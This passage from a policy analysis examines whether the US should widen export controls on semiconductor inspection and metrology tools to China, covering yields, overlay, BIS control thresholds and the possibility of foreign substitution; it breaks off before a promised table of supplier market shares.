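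Poor tools could stop yield from improving as well as delay it. If engineers merely take longer to find each defect, they reach the same yield later, by about nine months in this example. If they cannot find one important class of defect by any method, defect density stops falling. A floor of 0.2 would hold the large chip's yield at 30 per cent for as long as it lasted. A lasting floor would benefit the United States far more than a delay, but it would exist only if electrical tests, slower microscopes and tools from other countries all failed to reveal the defect.

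Fuller also wrote that KLA, the market leader, receives data from the advanced factories that run its machines and uses it to make the machines more precise. A Chinese factory with a KLA tool therefore benefits indirectly from problems that engineers elsewhere have already run into.

### Overlay measurement and repeated patterning

The argument about overlay is more specific. China cannot buy EUV scanners, so its factories print advanced chips with immersion scanners, older machines that use deep-ultraviolet light and a film of water under the lens. According to Lithos Graphien (2023), a pseudonymous lithography engineer writing in *Litho World & Commerce*, the finest feature these machines can print in one exposure is about 38 nanometres, so a line and the gap beside it take up 76. But STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open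 a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process and measured lines that repeated every 32.5 nanometres.

Factories close that gap by patterning one layer several times. In the most direct method, the scanner prints a sparse set of lines, the factory etches them, and the scanner prints another set between them. If the second set lands 3 nanometres too far left, the space to the left of each new line shrinks by 3 nanometres and some lines may touch. Graphien wrote that early 7-nanometre processes needed three or four exposures for a handful of critical layers.

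Graphien listed several ways to reduce overlay error with an old scanner. A factory can send a wafer through the same scanner for every critical exposure, because switching between matched machines nearly doubles the error. It can also take more measurements and reprint poor exposures more often, correcting for the error it has just measured.

An error budget shows how these combine. The numbers below, in nanometres, are invented. Suppose a layer can tolerate an overlay error of 2.0 and the sources of error are independent, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

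| Set-up | Scanner | Wafer distortion left after correction | Measurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of several matched scanners | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| One dedicated scanner | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Dedicated scanner, many measurements, good overlay tool | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Dedicated scanner, many measurements, poorer overlay tool | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

In this example, the factory gets under the limit only if it dedicates a scanner, measures densely with a good tool, and corrects for the way each wafer has warped. With the poorer tool, it makes worse corrections and judges less reliably which wafers to print again.

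Western factories use these methods sparingly because they are expensive. A dedicated scanner can halt production if it breaks down, and if 30 per cent of wafers need reprinting, a factory needs about 30 per cent more scanners. But Graphien noted that immersion scanners run more than 97 per cent of the time, so dedicating one is less risky than it sounds, and that a factory can solve much of the problem by buying more scanners and overlay tools. Three years later, the same writer reported in *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) that Chinese factories kept making advanced chips with the Western lithography tools they could still buy, by following practices that most Western factories avoid.

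China already has many scanners. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, relayed a report that 270 of the 343 were machines from the Dutch company ASML able to make 7-nanometre processors. A ban on new scanners therefore does little to reduce present output, which makes it more attractive to restrict the tools that make old scanners accurate. However, in a 2023 article, Graphien discussed the rules for scanners but did not call for controls on overlay tools.

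Graphien also raised a serious objection to such controls, writing that "self-aligned" methods can make tight overlay control unnecessary. The factory prints one coarse set of lines, deposits a thin film on their sides, then removes the original lines and keeps the film. Each printed line leaves two lines of film, and a second round leaves four. The thickness of the film sets the distance between lines, rather than the accuracy of a later exposure.

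Analysts disagree about what this means for overlay. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* said overlay control is critical to self-aligned quadruple patterning because four layers of lithography have to line up. The teardown of SMIC's chip fits Graphien's account better, at least for the lines themselves. STEEL Team and colleagues concluded that SMIC probably formed the chip's transistor fins by using a single exposure to print a pattern that repeated every 128 nanometres, then using films to divide that spacing by four, to about 32 nanometres.

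Overlay still matters for the further exposures that cut the lines into segments and connect them to the layers above and below, because these have to land in the right place. STEEL Team and colleagues wrote that SMIC's tighter patterning brought more masks and greater sensitivity to overlay. Self-aligned patterning also makes other measurements more important, because a film that is slightly too thick changes the width of the lines or the gaps. The narrow wires in SMIC's lowest metal layer alternated between roughly 21.5 and 24 nanometres in width, a pattern that fits two rounds of film. A control on overlay tools alone would miss part of what SMIC has to measure, so the case is stronger for controlling metrology as a whole, including film thickness and line width.

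KLA has made a similar point about where errors come from, though it has an interest in selling the tools. In an announcement carried by Silicon Semiconductor, one of its executives said that chipmakers at the 7- and 5-nanometre generations found it increasingly hard to locate the sources of overlay error and had to look beyond the scanner to every mask and wafer step.

Chip stacking adds a use for overlay tools outside the front end of the factory. Huawei plans to bond two layers of logic face to face to make up for its less advanced transistors, with the first such AI chip scheduled for 2030. The layers must be aligned to within nanometres. Epoch AI listed the inspection and overlay tools for this bonding as free of export controls. Yield losses compound in a stack. If 70 per cent of layers work, about half of the pairs do, and if 12 per cent work, only about 1 per cent of the pairs do,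 before counting any failure in the bond. This argument for wider controls does not depend on tools being diverted from mature-node factories, because the present entries were written with wafer patterning in mind.

### What Chinese factories achieve

Public estimates of Chinese yields are scattered, and most are second-hand. They also refer to chips of very different sizes.

| Product or process | Estimated yield | Source and status |
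|---|---|---|
| SMIC's second 7-nanometre-class process | "Good"; a 10% figure is wrong | SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm |
| Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip, same process | 20% | Press report that Tom's Hardware thought too low |
| AI chips that SMIC makes for the Chinese designer Cambricon | About 20% | Tom's Hardware |
| SMIC's 5-nanometre process | As low as 20% | AEI |
| Huawei phone chip of 137 mm² | 70% | An assumption by Epoch AI |

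The estimate for the 5-nanometre process comes from *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank AEI. The report also puts SMIC's costs at 40 to 50 per cent above those of TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader. The doubts about the Ascend figure come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, which argues that a 20 per cent yield would make production financially unreasonable. This argument is weak if the state is willing to pay for production anyway.

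Some of these estimates conflict less than they appear to. If the Ascend 910B uses a die of about 665 square millimetres, like those in the 910C, a 20 per cent yield implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre under the Poisson model. At that defect density, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield about 72 per cent, which is close to Epoch AI's assumption. The same factory could therefore have good yields on phone chips and poor yields on AI chips, so a yield figure is of little use for judging a process unless the chip size is known. The calculation does not confirm either figure, since the 20 per cent yield comes from a disputed report and Epoch AI's figure is an assumption.

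Tom's Hardware compared the Cambricon result with test runs of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which yielded more than 60 per cent. Unless the test chips were as large as Cambricon's, the gap in defect density is smaller than the gap in yield. Cambricon's failures also include chips that worked but missed their speed or voltage targets, and defect inspection may not show why.

Newer reporting from SemiAnalysis writers is less favourable to SMIC than SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC's second 7-nanometre-class process. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, described yields on large chips as rumoured to be poor, particularly the share of chips meeting speed and power targets. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, also called SMIC's 7-nanometre-class yields poor but expected them to improve. The process is evidently good enough to ship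 phones in quantity. But the argument about inspection depends on how fast its yield has risen, which is much harder to establish from single estimates for different chips.

### From low yield to inspection tools

Low yields at SMIC would not by themselves show that inspection tools are the constraint. Patel and colleagues attributed the poor yields to an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making large dies, but did not estimate how much each contributed. The export controls also cover far more than inspection and metrology. SMIC has no EUV scanners, so it has to add patterning steps, each of which can create defects. It may also have trouble getting spare parts and service for its etch and deposition tools. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* described a US bet that Chinese yields would fall to critically low levels without foreign help in maintaining lithography,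 deposition, etch and other tools. If that is right, Washington can reduce yields by restricting many kinds of equipment, and the yield argument does not favor controls on inspection tools in particular.

The mechanism is convincing, but the size of the effect remains uncertain because none of the Chinese estimates isolates what inspection tools contribute. To measure that, a researcher would need two production lines with the same process and scanners but different inspection equipment, or one line that suddenly lost its inspection tools and little else. Fuller found that US officials licensed sales to YMTC, China's main maker of NAND memory, much more strictly after they put it on the Entity List in December 2022. But the listing restricted every kind of American tool at once, so a later change in YMTC's yield could not be attributed to inspection alone.

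Chinese buyers' behaviour is indirect evidence that the tools are valuable. KLA's sales in China held up in early 2025 while other American toolmakers' sales dipped, and an analyst told Fortune (2025) that Chinese foundries "will do anything to acquire metrology tools". He attributed this to the lack of a domestic alternative. But the remark covers all foundries, including those making mature-node chips, and a factory may badly want a tool that would add only a few percentage points to its yield.

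Engineers also have partial substitutes. They can put small electrical test structures on the wafer and probe them part-way through production. They can test memory blocks, where a failed cell's address shows where the fault is, and cut the chip open there. They can scan a small area with a slow electron-beam tool, or run older optical tools at a more sensitive but slower setting, buying several to make up for the lost speed. These methods all work best on defects that repeat in the same place. Rare, random particles are harder because engineers have to search a large area to find enough of them. Withholding the best inspection tools would therefore probably do the most to slow the reduction of random defects, which are the defects that harm large AI chips most.

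The argument is weaker still because a government that wants its own AI chips for strategic reasons can pay for production in which four of every five chips fail. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China's advanced logic factories would not be viable without subsidy, but that the subsidy required was tiny next to what China had spent on industries such as solar power and steel. SemiAnalysis calculated that doubling lithography costs would raise the cost of a 14-nanometre-class wafer by only about 19 per cent.

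China can also make more wafers. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relayed a Japanese press report that China wanted to raise its output of 7- and 5-nanometre-class chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. Patel and colleagues estimated a higher starting point, with SMIC's advanced capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. At a 20 per cent yield, making five times as many wafers would add as many working chips as raising the yield to 100 per cent, and if the yield were already above 20 per cent, no improvement in it could match a fivefold expansion.

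Advocates of wider controls reasonably answer that subsidies pay for wasted wafers but do not create scanner time, and the supply of scanners is limited. At a 20 per cent yield, SMIC uses the scanner time of five chips to get one that works. Raising the yield to 40 per cent would increase its output as much as doubling its scanners. Patel and colleagues argued similarly in 2025 that small gains in yield would let SMIC produce several million Ascend dies from a smaller share of its capacity. A factory that expands fivefold also needs roughly five times as many inspection tools to keep sampling at the same rate, so expansion does not remove China's need for them.

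For now, however, Chinese AI chip production is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor, rather than by logic yield. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could have more than five million Ascend 910C chips in 2026 if memory were available for every logic die, but only about 300,000 with the memory they expected. Huawei has since eased the shortage with slower memory and foreign stockpiles. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, half of them with slower memory, but Epoch AI still identified memory as the main constraint. While memory remains this scarce, a better inspection tool at SMIC would add few AI chips.

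The same tool might add more at a memory factory, because every die in a memory stack has to work. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, to need time to improve its yields on stacked memory. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, after which SMIC's output of logic wafers could become the limit. The yield argument for wider controls is therefore stronger today for DRAM tools than for logic tools, where it depends mostly on what happens after 2028.

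## The case for narrow controls: tools used at every chip generation

The main argument for narrow controls is that factories use inspection and metrology tools to make every generation of chip. A factory that makes chips for washing machines has to find particles, bridges and broken lines, and it measures films, line widths and overlay with the same types of instrument as a factory that makes AI processors. A licence requirement on every sale of these tools to China would therefore cover a great deal of equipment that is never used to make advanced-node chips.

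Supporters of wider controls can reply that tools that do the same job differ in performance. Some detect much smaller defects than others, so officials could require a licence for the more sensitive ones, whoever the buyer is, without adding controls on the rest. This would work only if a sensitivity or accuracy threshold separates the tools that mature-node factories need from those that advanced-node factories need.

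### A test of exclusive use

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the strict part of 3B001 for tools that are used only to make advanced-node chips or were designed specifically to make them. It put tools that help make such chips but also have "legitimate applications in non-advanced-node production" in 3B993 and 3B994. BIS concluded that these tools did not warrant a nationwide licence requirement or a presumption that it would refuse applications.

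The reasoning supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. If a mature-node factory has a legitimate use for a tool, BIS should not apply a presumption of denial, but it could still require the seller to apply for a license, as it already does for a 3B001 etch tool. A countrywide control on inspection tools could work the same way, and mature-node factories would in principle still receive them. The case against such a control therefore rests on the burden of licensing itself, including the loss of customers who buy elsewhere to avoid the wait.

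A commenter on the October 2022 rule asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt two older entries, 3B991 and 3B992, from the restriction on supplies to Chinese toolmakers. The commenter said that products in these entries were useful at every chip generation and had generally needed no licence for China before the rule. BIS replied in 2023 that the products remained free of controls for China in general, but it declined to exempt them from the toolmaker restriction.

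Another comment was that American controls on such products would fail because the products were already widely available in China and allied governments were very unlikely to restrict them. BIS answered only that it gave priority to coordinating with other governments. BIS refused a request in a further comment to let Chinese companies make tools for older chips, but it invited companies to name tools that factories use exclusively for those chips.

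BIS treats a tool used at every chip generation more leniently when an American company sells the finished tool than when the company supplies a Chinese toolmaker. The strictest control on finished tools covers only those used exclusively for advanced-node chips, so a tool used at every generation faces a lighter one. When the company supplies a Chinese toolmaker, BIS has offered to consider relief only for tools used exclusively for older chips, which excludes the same tool. Fear of a domestic Chinese equipment industry explains the difference, but BIS evidently does not consider wide use enough, by itself, to exempt a product.

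### What mature-node factories buy

Optical inspection works the same way whether the transistors are flat or raised, and whether the chips go into a car or a data centre. A film-thickness tool needs a new set of computed spectra for each stack of films, but its lamp, lenses and detector stay the same. Unpatterned-wafer inspection is the most generic type, because the wafers carry no circuits.

A mature-node factory may also have good reason to buy an inspection tool more sensitive than its chips require. Inspection tools run more slowly at sensitive settings, so a tool with sensitivity to spare can do an undemanding job quickly. For example, a hypothetical factory starts 40,000 wafers a month and inspects one in 50 at each of 20 steps, for a total of 16,000 inspections a month. It needs to find 25-nanometre defects.

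| Smallest defect the tool can find | Setting needed to find 25 nm defects | Wafers per hour | Tools needed, at 600 hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 nm | Slowest | 2 | 14 |
| 15 nm | Fast | 10 | 3 |

The factory would sensibly choose the second tool, which is sensitive enough for 3B993, although it makes nothing advanced.

Reliability is another reason. A defect too small to break a wire may still leave it thin, so the chip passes its tests but fails years later. Makers of chips for cars or medical devices therefore look for defects that a maker of chips for toys would ignore.

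China's mature-node factories process far more wafers than its advanced ones, so they probably account for much of the country's demand for process-control tools. Published figures seldom show that demand separately. *SIA Comments on SME IFR* (2024), from the American chip industry's trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, describes China as the largest market for chipmaking equipment but does not divide the market by type of tool or generation of chip. A countrywide control would therefore probably affect a large amount of trade, but the amount is hard to establish from outside the industry.

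The association's comments are more useful on the burden of licensing. It wrote that many companies had waited years for licences, and that toolmakers had to prepare thousands of applications while their foreign competitors prepared none, which gave buyers everywhere a reason to avoid American tools. Yet by the association's own account, the policy favoured approval when a foreign tool could do the same job. If its complaints are accurate, a countrywide control would burden toolmakers even if applications were reviewed leniently. However, the association has an interest in fewer licence requirements, and it did not count the delayed applications or lost sales.

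It also argued that broad controls help Chinese toolmakers. When controls cover only the most advanced products, a potential competitor has little commercial reason to invest heavily, because the market closed to foreigners is small and the technology keeps changing. Extending controls to less capable products gives the competitor a much larger home market, which can pay for more development. By the same argument, broad controls on process control tools would give Chinese inspection companies the steady orders they need to improve, from Chinese factories making mature-node chips.

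The association's evidence only partly supports this argument. According to an analysis it cited, local manufacturers won 47.25 per cent of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders between January and August 2023. At that time the countrywide control covered only a short list of deposition tools, so Chinese toolmakers were gaining ground under fairly narrow controls. The association attributed these gains to limits on servicing American machines already in Chinese factories, but buyers may also have feared that wider restrictions were coming. The figure covers many kinds of machinery, so it is weak evidence about inspection tools.

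A year later, the Semiconductor Industry Association returned to the subject in its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), filed two weeks after a separate submission on the December 2024 rule. The association asked the Commerce Department to assess whether past restrictions on chip technology had achieved their aims and how far foreign products had displaced American ones. The request is reasonable, but it concerns chip controls in general and provides no new evidence about inspection tools.

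### The legal limits

BIS defined the wafer tools it listed in December 2024 by the job they do and at least one measure of performance or design. A tool falls under a paragraph only if it meets the conditions in both of the right-hand columns.

| Tool and entry | Main conditions | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned-wafer inspection, 3B993 | Accepts wafers of 300 mm or more; designed or modified to detect defects of 21 nm or less | Any one of: light shorter than 400 nm; an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nm or better; a cold field emission source; two or more electron-beam sources |
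| Wafer-shape metrology, 3B993 | Stands alone; measures the wafer before exposure | Designed to use the measurements to improve overlay or focus on an EUV scanner, or on an immersion scanner with a numerical aperture above 1.3 |
| Overlay and focus metrology, 3B993 | Measures product wafers after resist development or etch by image or diffraction; overlay accuracy of 0.5 nm or better | Either designed for integration with a track, or able to change wavelength and take a measurement in under 25 milliseconds |
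| Optical film and shape metrology, 3B994 | Designed for 300 mm wafers and for volume production | Contains software designed for measuring non-planar transistors |

These limits would matter far more to American sellers if BIS applied them countrywide, because they would then determine which tools a mature-node factory could buy without a licence.

The wafer-size condition does little to limit the controls to advanced chipmaking. It leaves out tools that accept only the 200-millimetre wafers common in older factories, but many mature-node factories use 300-millimetre wafers, as advanced-node factories do. The condition therefore reflects a factory's age better than the generation of chips it makes.

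### Finding defects of 21 nanometres

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it believed the ability to detect defects of 21 nanometres or less was critical for advanced-node production. It did not explain why it chose that threshold. As a rule of thumb, a defect starts to do damage when it is about half as wide as the narrowest line or gap. A rough calculation from that rule suggests that 21 nanometres is close to the boundary between mature and advanced logic.

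| Process | Finest wiring repeats every | Width of a line or gap | Smallest damaging defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical 28 nm, a mature node | 90 nm | 45 nm | About 22 nm |
| Typical 16/14 nm, an advanced node | 64 nm | 32 nm | 16 nm |
| SMIC's newest process | 32.5 nm | About 16 nm | About 8 nm |

The calculation assumes that lines and gaps are equally wide, which is not always true in real processes. It still puts the limit within about a nanometre of what a 28-nanometre factory needs, so the factory's operator could reasonably want a tool on the controlled side, if only for some margin.

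ASML, which sells inspection tools as well as scanners, has given a figure close to the one for SMIC's process. It told investors that leading factories now deal with defects below 10 nanometres, as van Gerven reported in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (2025). 3B993 covers tools that find defects of 21 nanometres *or less*, which makes it broader than a control set at 10 nanometres. It includes the best tools on the market along with others that a leading factory would consider obsolete for its finest layers.

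The best tools in the entry clearly do a much harder job than those that barely qualify, because smaller particles scatter much less light. For an isolated particle much smaller than the wavelength, the scattered light falls with the sixth power of the particle's diameter, so a 10-nanometre particle scatters about 86 times less light than a 21-nanometre one. Circuit patterns complicate this relationship by adding scattered light of their own.

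A tool just outside the limit would still be useful in an advanced-node factory, because large defects do more harm than small ones. In a common model, the number of defects falls with the cube of their size, while the chance that a defect ruins a chip rises in proportion to how far its size exceeds the smallest damaging size, *s*. If a tool finds everything of size *x* or larger, the share of fatal defects it finds is

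2(s/x) − (s/x)².

For SMIC's newest process, *s* is about 8 nanometres. A tool that detects defects down to 22 nanometres, just outside 3B993, would find only 13 per cent of the defects larger than *s*, but 59 per cent of the fatal ones. That 59 per cent falls to about 50 per cent if the chance of harm stops rising once a defect is sure to hit something. The fatal defects it missed would badly hurt yield on a large AI chip, so SMIC would still want a better tool, but a 22-nanometre tool would help it through much of its early yield learning.

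BIS could cover that tool by raising the limit to, say, 30 nanometres, but the rule would then also cover more of the tools that a 28-nanometre factory needs for ordinary production. The strongest technical argument for narrow controls is that no single limit can cover every tool useful to SMIC's advanced lines without also covering some that are useful to its mature ones.

The limit is also hard to apply, because the smallest defect a tool can detect depends on the defect's material, the pattern around it, the scanning speed and the number of false alarms that engineers will tolerate. The entry does not specify a test wafer, a speed or a detection rate. A toolmaker might honestly rate a tool at 24 nanometres on a difficult layer, while a customer runs the same tool on a slow recipe and finds 18-nanometre defects on an easier layer.

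A tool's legal classification depends on what its maker designed or modified it to detect, so the customer's recipe may not affect it. Two sellers could therefore classify similar machines differently. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained in 2024 that complex rules were already causing such inconsistencies.

A fixed limit also becomes less selective as tools improve. The 600-nanometre limit in the older entry 3B992 now excludes practically no modern patterned-wafer tool, and the 21-nanometre limit will also exclude fewer tools as mature-node factories replace their machines with better ones. BIS promised to review 3B994 continually, and 3B993 needs the same review if its limits are to remain meaningful.

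### Light and electron beams

The conditions on light and electron beams are meant to pick out the more capable tools. Shorter wavelengths make small particles easier to see because scattering is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength. A tiny particle scatters 200-nanometre light 16 times as strongly as 400-nanometre light, which is at the border between visible light and ultraviolet.

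But toolmakers adopted ultraviolet light well before the 16/14-nanometre generation. The Bureau of Industry and Security also noted that a tool meets the wavelength condition if its light can be tuned both above and below 400 nanometres. Practically any optical tool that can find a 21-nanometre defect on a patterned wafer will therefore meet it, so the condition does little to narrow the control.

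The electron-beam conditions exclude more tools. Resolution is the finest detail the beam can distinguish. A cold field emission source uses a strong electric field to draw electrons from a very sharp, unheated tip. The electrons leave with nearly the same energy, which makes them easier to focus into a small spot. A tool with several sources can scan several places at once.

A machine with one conventional heated source and a resolution of 1.8 nanometres would meet none of these conditions, yet it could easily show a 10-nanometre defect. It would be slow, but a factory could use it on small areas or buy several.

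The multiple-beam condition also has a gap, because it is based on the number of electron sources, and some multi-beam designs split the electrons from a single source into many beams. Such a machine could be as fast as those BIS was concerned about without meeting the condition, although the entry would still cover it if its resolution were good enough.

The paragraph does not cover some other techniques, such as atomic-force tools, which trace the surface of a wafer with a fine tip and can measure very small features. Van Gerven wrote that Nearfield Instruments, which uses this technique, appeared to be unaffected by a matching Dutch rule because the rule did not mention it. The American paragraph also excludes these tools because it requires a light source or an electron beam of the listed kinds. This exclusion has little practical effect for now, because searching a whole wafer with a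 tip is slow.

### Overlay and wafer shape

Overlay accuracy separates 28-nanometre factories from advanced ones somewhat better than defect size does. Engineers often allow an overlay error of about a fifth of the line width and want the measurement error to be at most a tenth of that. A 28-nanometre factory with 45-nanometre lines can therefore tolerate an overlay error of 9 nanometres and needs measurements accurate to 0.9 nanometres. At 16/14 nanometres, measurements must be accurate to about 0.6 nanometres, and repeated patterning tightens the requirement. By this estimate, a control limit of 0.5 nanometres covers tools more accurate than a 28-nanometre factory strictly needs, but misses some that would be accurate enough for the oldest advanced-node logic.

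A small change of specification could take a tool outside the limit while barely increasing the buyer's total error. In the earlier error budget for repeated patterning, the best arrangement had a total error of 1.91 nanometres, against a tolerance of 2.0, using a tool with a measurement error of 0.5. Raising the measurement error to 0.6 increases the total only to 1.93, because the scanner and the warped wafer contribute far more. The entry also leaves "accuracy" undefined. Toolmakers quote several figures for it, including how closely repeated readings agree and how much a reading changes when the wafer is turned around, so a seller has some choice of which one to compare with the limit.

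The further conditions on overlay tools concern speed and signal quality. A tool integrated with a track can measure wafers as they leave the developer, without moving them to another machine. A tool that changes wavelength rapidly can compare readings in different colours to identify targets that give unreliable readings. Etching and polishing can damage an overlay target unevenly, which shifts the reading by different amounts in different colours. Measuring 50 targets in three colours takes under four seconds at 25 milliseconds per measurement and 30 seconds at 200 milliseconds, not counting the time to move between targets.

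The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule implies that a tool must have both track integration and fast wavelength switching, but the legal text, which governs, requires only one of them. This makes the control much broader, because it includes stand-alone tools that switch quickly. The rule does not cover slower stand-alone tools, even if their accuracy is excellent. A factory could make up for the lost speed by buying more of them, as it could with slow inspection tools.

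The control paragraph on wafer shape is less selective. Factories use immersion scanners with a numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light a lens can handle) above 1.3 for both 28-nanometre and advanced chips. A mature-node factory with such a scanner therefore has an ordinary reason to buy the wafer-shape tool.

The paragraph also has two loopholes. It covers only stand-alone tools, so a toolmaker could build the same sensor into another machine. It also covers only tools designed to use their measurements to improve overlay or focus. A company might sell a general instrument for checking wafer flatness and leave the customer to write software that passes the results to the scanner.

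### Software for non-planar transistors

The condition for optical film and shape tools comes closest to describing a feature found only in advanced chips. Computing the spectrum of a raised transistor requires a more complicated model than computing that of a flat film. A factory that makes only planar logic doesn't need that model, so a countrywide control on tools containing it would affect such a factory little. The condition is an imperfect test for advanced chips because some power and memory chips have long used transistors with gates set into trenches, and 3B994 does not define "non-planar".

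The weakness is that software is easy to separate from the machine. A toolmaker can sell the instrument first and supply the model later, or the factory's own engineers can write one. A companion entry covers software for developing or producing the listed tools, but it does not mention software for using them. If the buyer is an advanced-node factory, the end-use control still requires a licence for software from an American supplier, but not for a model that the factory's engineers write themselves.

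Many instruments ship with dormant functions that the customer can activate later by buying a licence key. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security put keys that give access to a product under the same level of control as the product. It expressly kept its existing policies for keys that add a dormant function to a tool already in use, though it acknowledged that such a key can turn an uncontrolled product into a controlled one. A tool that ships with the software locked probably still "contains" it and so falls under 3B994, but it is less clear whether a tool that receives the software later does.

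The rules on supplies for toolmaking do not fully close this route either. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, BIS indicated in 2023 that it did not aim to restrict upgrades in China to tools made by American and allied companies. The association thought this sensible because companies could have exported the same types of upgraded tools without a licence. That reasoning weakens if BIS has made the new limits countrywide and an upgrade takes a tool past one of them.

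### How etch and deposition differ

Etch and deposition controls can often avoid these problems because the tools make structures, and some structures exist only in advanced chips. The clearest example is a tool that removes silicon-germanium quickly and leaves silicon intact. In December 2024, BIS added another such control, on tools that deposit insulation between metal lines repeating at less than 24 nanometres. No mature-node chip has wiring that fine, so a countrywide control on these tools doesn't affect mature-node factories. By contrast, an inspection tool that finds broken wires in advanced chips can also find them in older ones.

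But many of the etch and deposition limits are also numerical thresholds, with stricter and lighter levels of control. BIS applies a strict control to one type of vertical etch tool if its gas valves switch in under 300 milliseconds and the plate that holds the wafer has at least 20 separately heated zones. A similar tool falls under the lighter 3B993 control if its valves take up to 500 milliseconds and its plate has at least 10 zones. Neither pair of thresholds refers to a chip structure. For tools that deposit insulators in DRAM, the stricter entry applies to holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide, and the lighter one to holes more than 50 times as deep.

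A control that names a specific process can also cover the wrong tools. In comments on the 2022 rule, a company warned that one deposition paragraph also described tools that factories had used for mature-node chips for more than a decade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) declined to adopt the company's wording in 2023 and carried the control over to 3B001. BIS deleted the paragraph in December 2024, explaining that its parameters did not control the intended equipment and that other paragraphs did. In the same rule, BIS moved seven tools down to 3B993, which also shows how easily it could misjudge whether a process tool served only advanced chips.

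The comparison therefore explains why BIS found more etch and deposition tools to put under a countrywide control, but not why it put no wafer inspection tools there. BIS could have used two levels, as it did for etch, with a countrywide control on tools that find defects of 10 nanometres or less and the lighter control on those that find defects between 10 and 21 nanometres. A 28-nanometre factory would struggle to justify a 10-nanometre tool by the size of the defects it needs to find, and the 15-nanometre tool in the earlier example would still be available for fast inspection.

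Such a control would barely affect mature-node production, but it might not hinder an advanced-node factory much if the factory could get the next best tool through a mature-node buyer. In the model used above, a tool with a limit of 12 nanometres finds between 86 and 89 per cent of the fatal defects in SMIC's newest process. Lowering the control's threshold would restrict fewer of the tools that mature-node factories need but leave better tools outside the countrywide control, and raising it would have the opposite effects.

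The Netherlands has tried something closer to a countrywide control. From 1 April 2025 it required a licence to export optical and electron-beam tools designed to find defects of 21 nanometres or less, and van Gerven described the requirement as applying to the tools, with no exemption for mature-node buyers. ASML told him it expected no additional impact. But ASML earns most of its revenue from lithography, so its response is weak evidence of what the same rule would cost an American company like KLA, which depends on process control.

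## Whether China could replace US tools

Under a countrywide control, KLA would lose its Chinese customers, but Chinese factories would be little affected if ASML or another foreign company could supply the tools KLA could no longer sell. Supporters and opponents of wider controls agree on this principle, but supporters point to KLA's dominance and opponents to its Japanese, Dutch, Israeli and Chinese rivals. Both sides can find good examples because process control is a dozen or so separate markets, and KLA is much stronger in some than in others.

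US export regulations treat an item as available abroad when a foreign source can supply it in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. There is a precedent in etch tools, which the United States stopped controlling in 2015 because comparable tools were available from outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, to which China does not belong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in 2022 that Lam Research, a large American maker of etch tools, had described a 2015 change as ending the last restriction on any of its technologies.

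Patel and Ahmad raised the same worry in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), when Washington was considering new controls. They warned that if the United States restricted dry etch tools, Chinese factories would rapidly replace Lam's machines with those of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company. They expected controls on some deposition tools to benefit ASM International, a Dutch company, in the same way. They thought a better target was a type of tool for which two American companies held about 95 per cent of the market.

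BIS still listed several etch tools later that year. Japan had by then restricted some of its own etch and deposition tools, which weakened the objection. But if market share had been the only consideration, process control would have been a better candidate for early controls than etch, because American companies held a larger share of the process control market.

### How dominant KLA is

*KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (Castellano, 2026) put KLA's share of inspection and metrology at 73.8 per cent in 2025, up from 72.6 per cent in 2024. Applied Materials, also American, came second with 9.8 per cent. The Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, put KLA's share at about 60 per cent and saw no credible competitor of similar scale.

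Much of the gap between these figures probably comes from different definitions of the market. Castellano put the market at $12.9 billion in 2025, so his figures imply KLA sales of about $9.5 billion. Those sales would be only half of the $19.1 billion market counted by the research firm Yole. KLA has a large lead by all of these measures, but an argument that depends on its share being 74 per cent rather than 60 is weak.

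Foreign suppliers would also need enough capacity. According to Yole, China bought about 23 per cent of the world's process-control equipment in 2025. If KLA and Applied Materials have the same share in China as elsewhere, and both lost all their sales there, Castellano's figures imply that the remaining suppliers would have to make about 2.2 times as much equipment as they do now to fill the gap. If KLA's share is 60 per cent, they would have to make about 1.5 times as much.

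Foreign companies could not replace US tools quickly. In KLA's *Q4 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), its finance chief said that customers waited about a year for a typical tool and 18 to 24 months for some, and that adding capacity for components such as optics took 12 to 24 months. Rivals that use similar components would probably face similar delays, so a control might hold Chinese factories back for a year or two even if foreign companies could eventually replace the US tools. However, the long waits also give all of KLA's customers a reason to try a competitor, even without a control.

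### Where foreign companies compete

The sales figures in the table below come from the research firm VLSI, as quoted in the 2025 annual report summary of the Chinese toolmaker Skyverse (中科飞测, *2025年年度报告摘要*, 2026). The last column is a judgment of how much weight the objection "others will supply it" deserves if the United States acts alone. It excludes Chinese suppliers.

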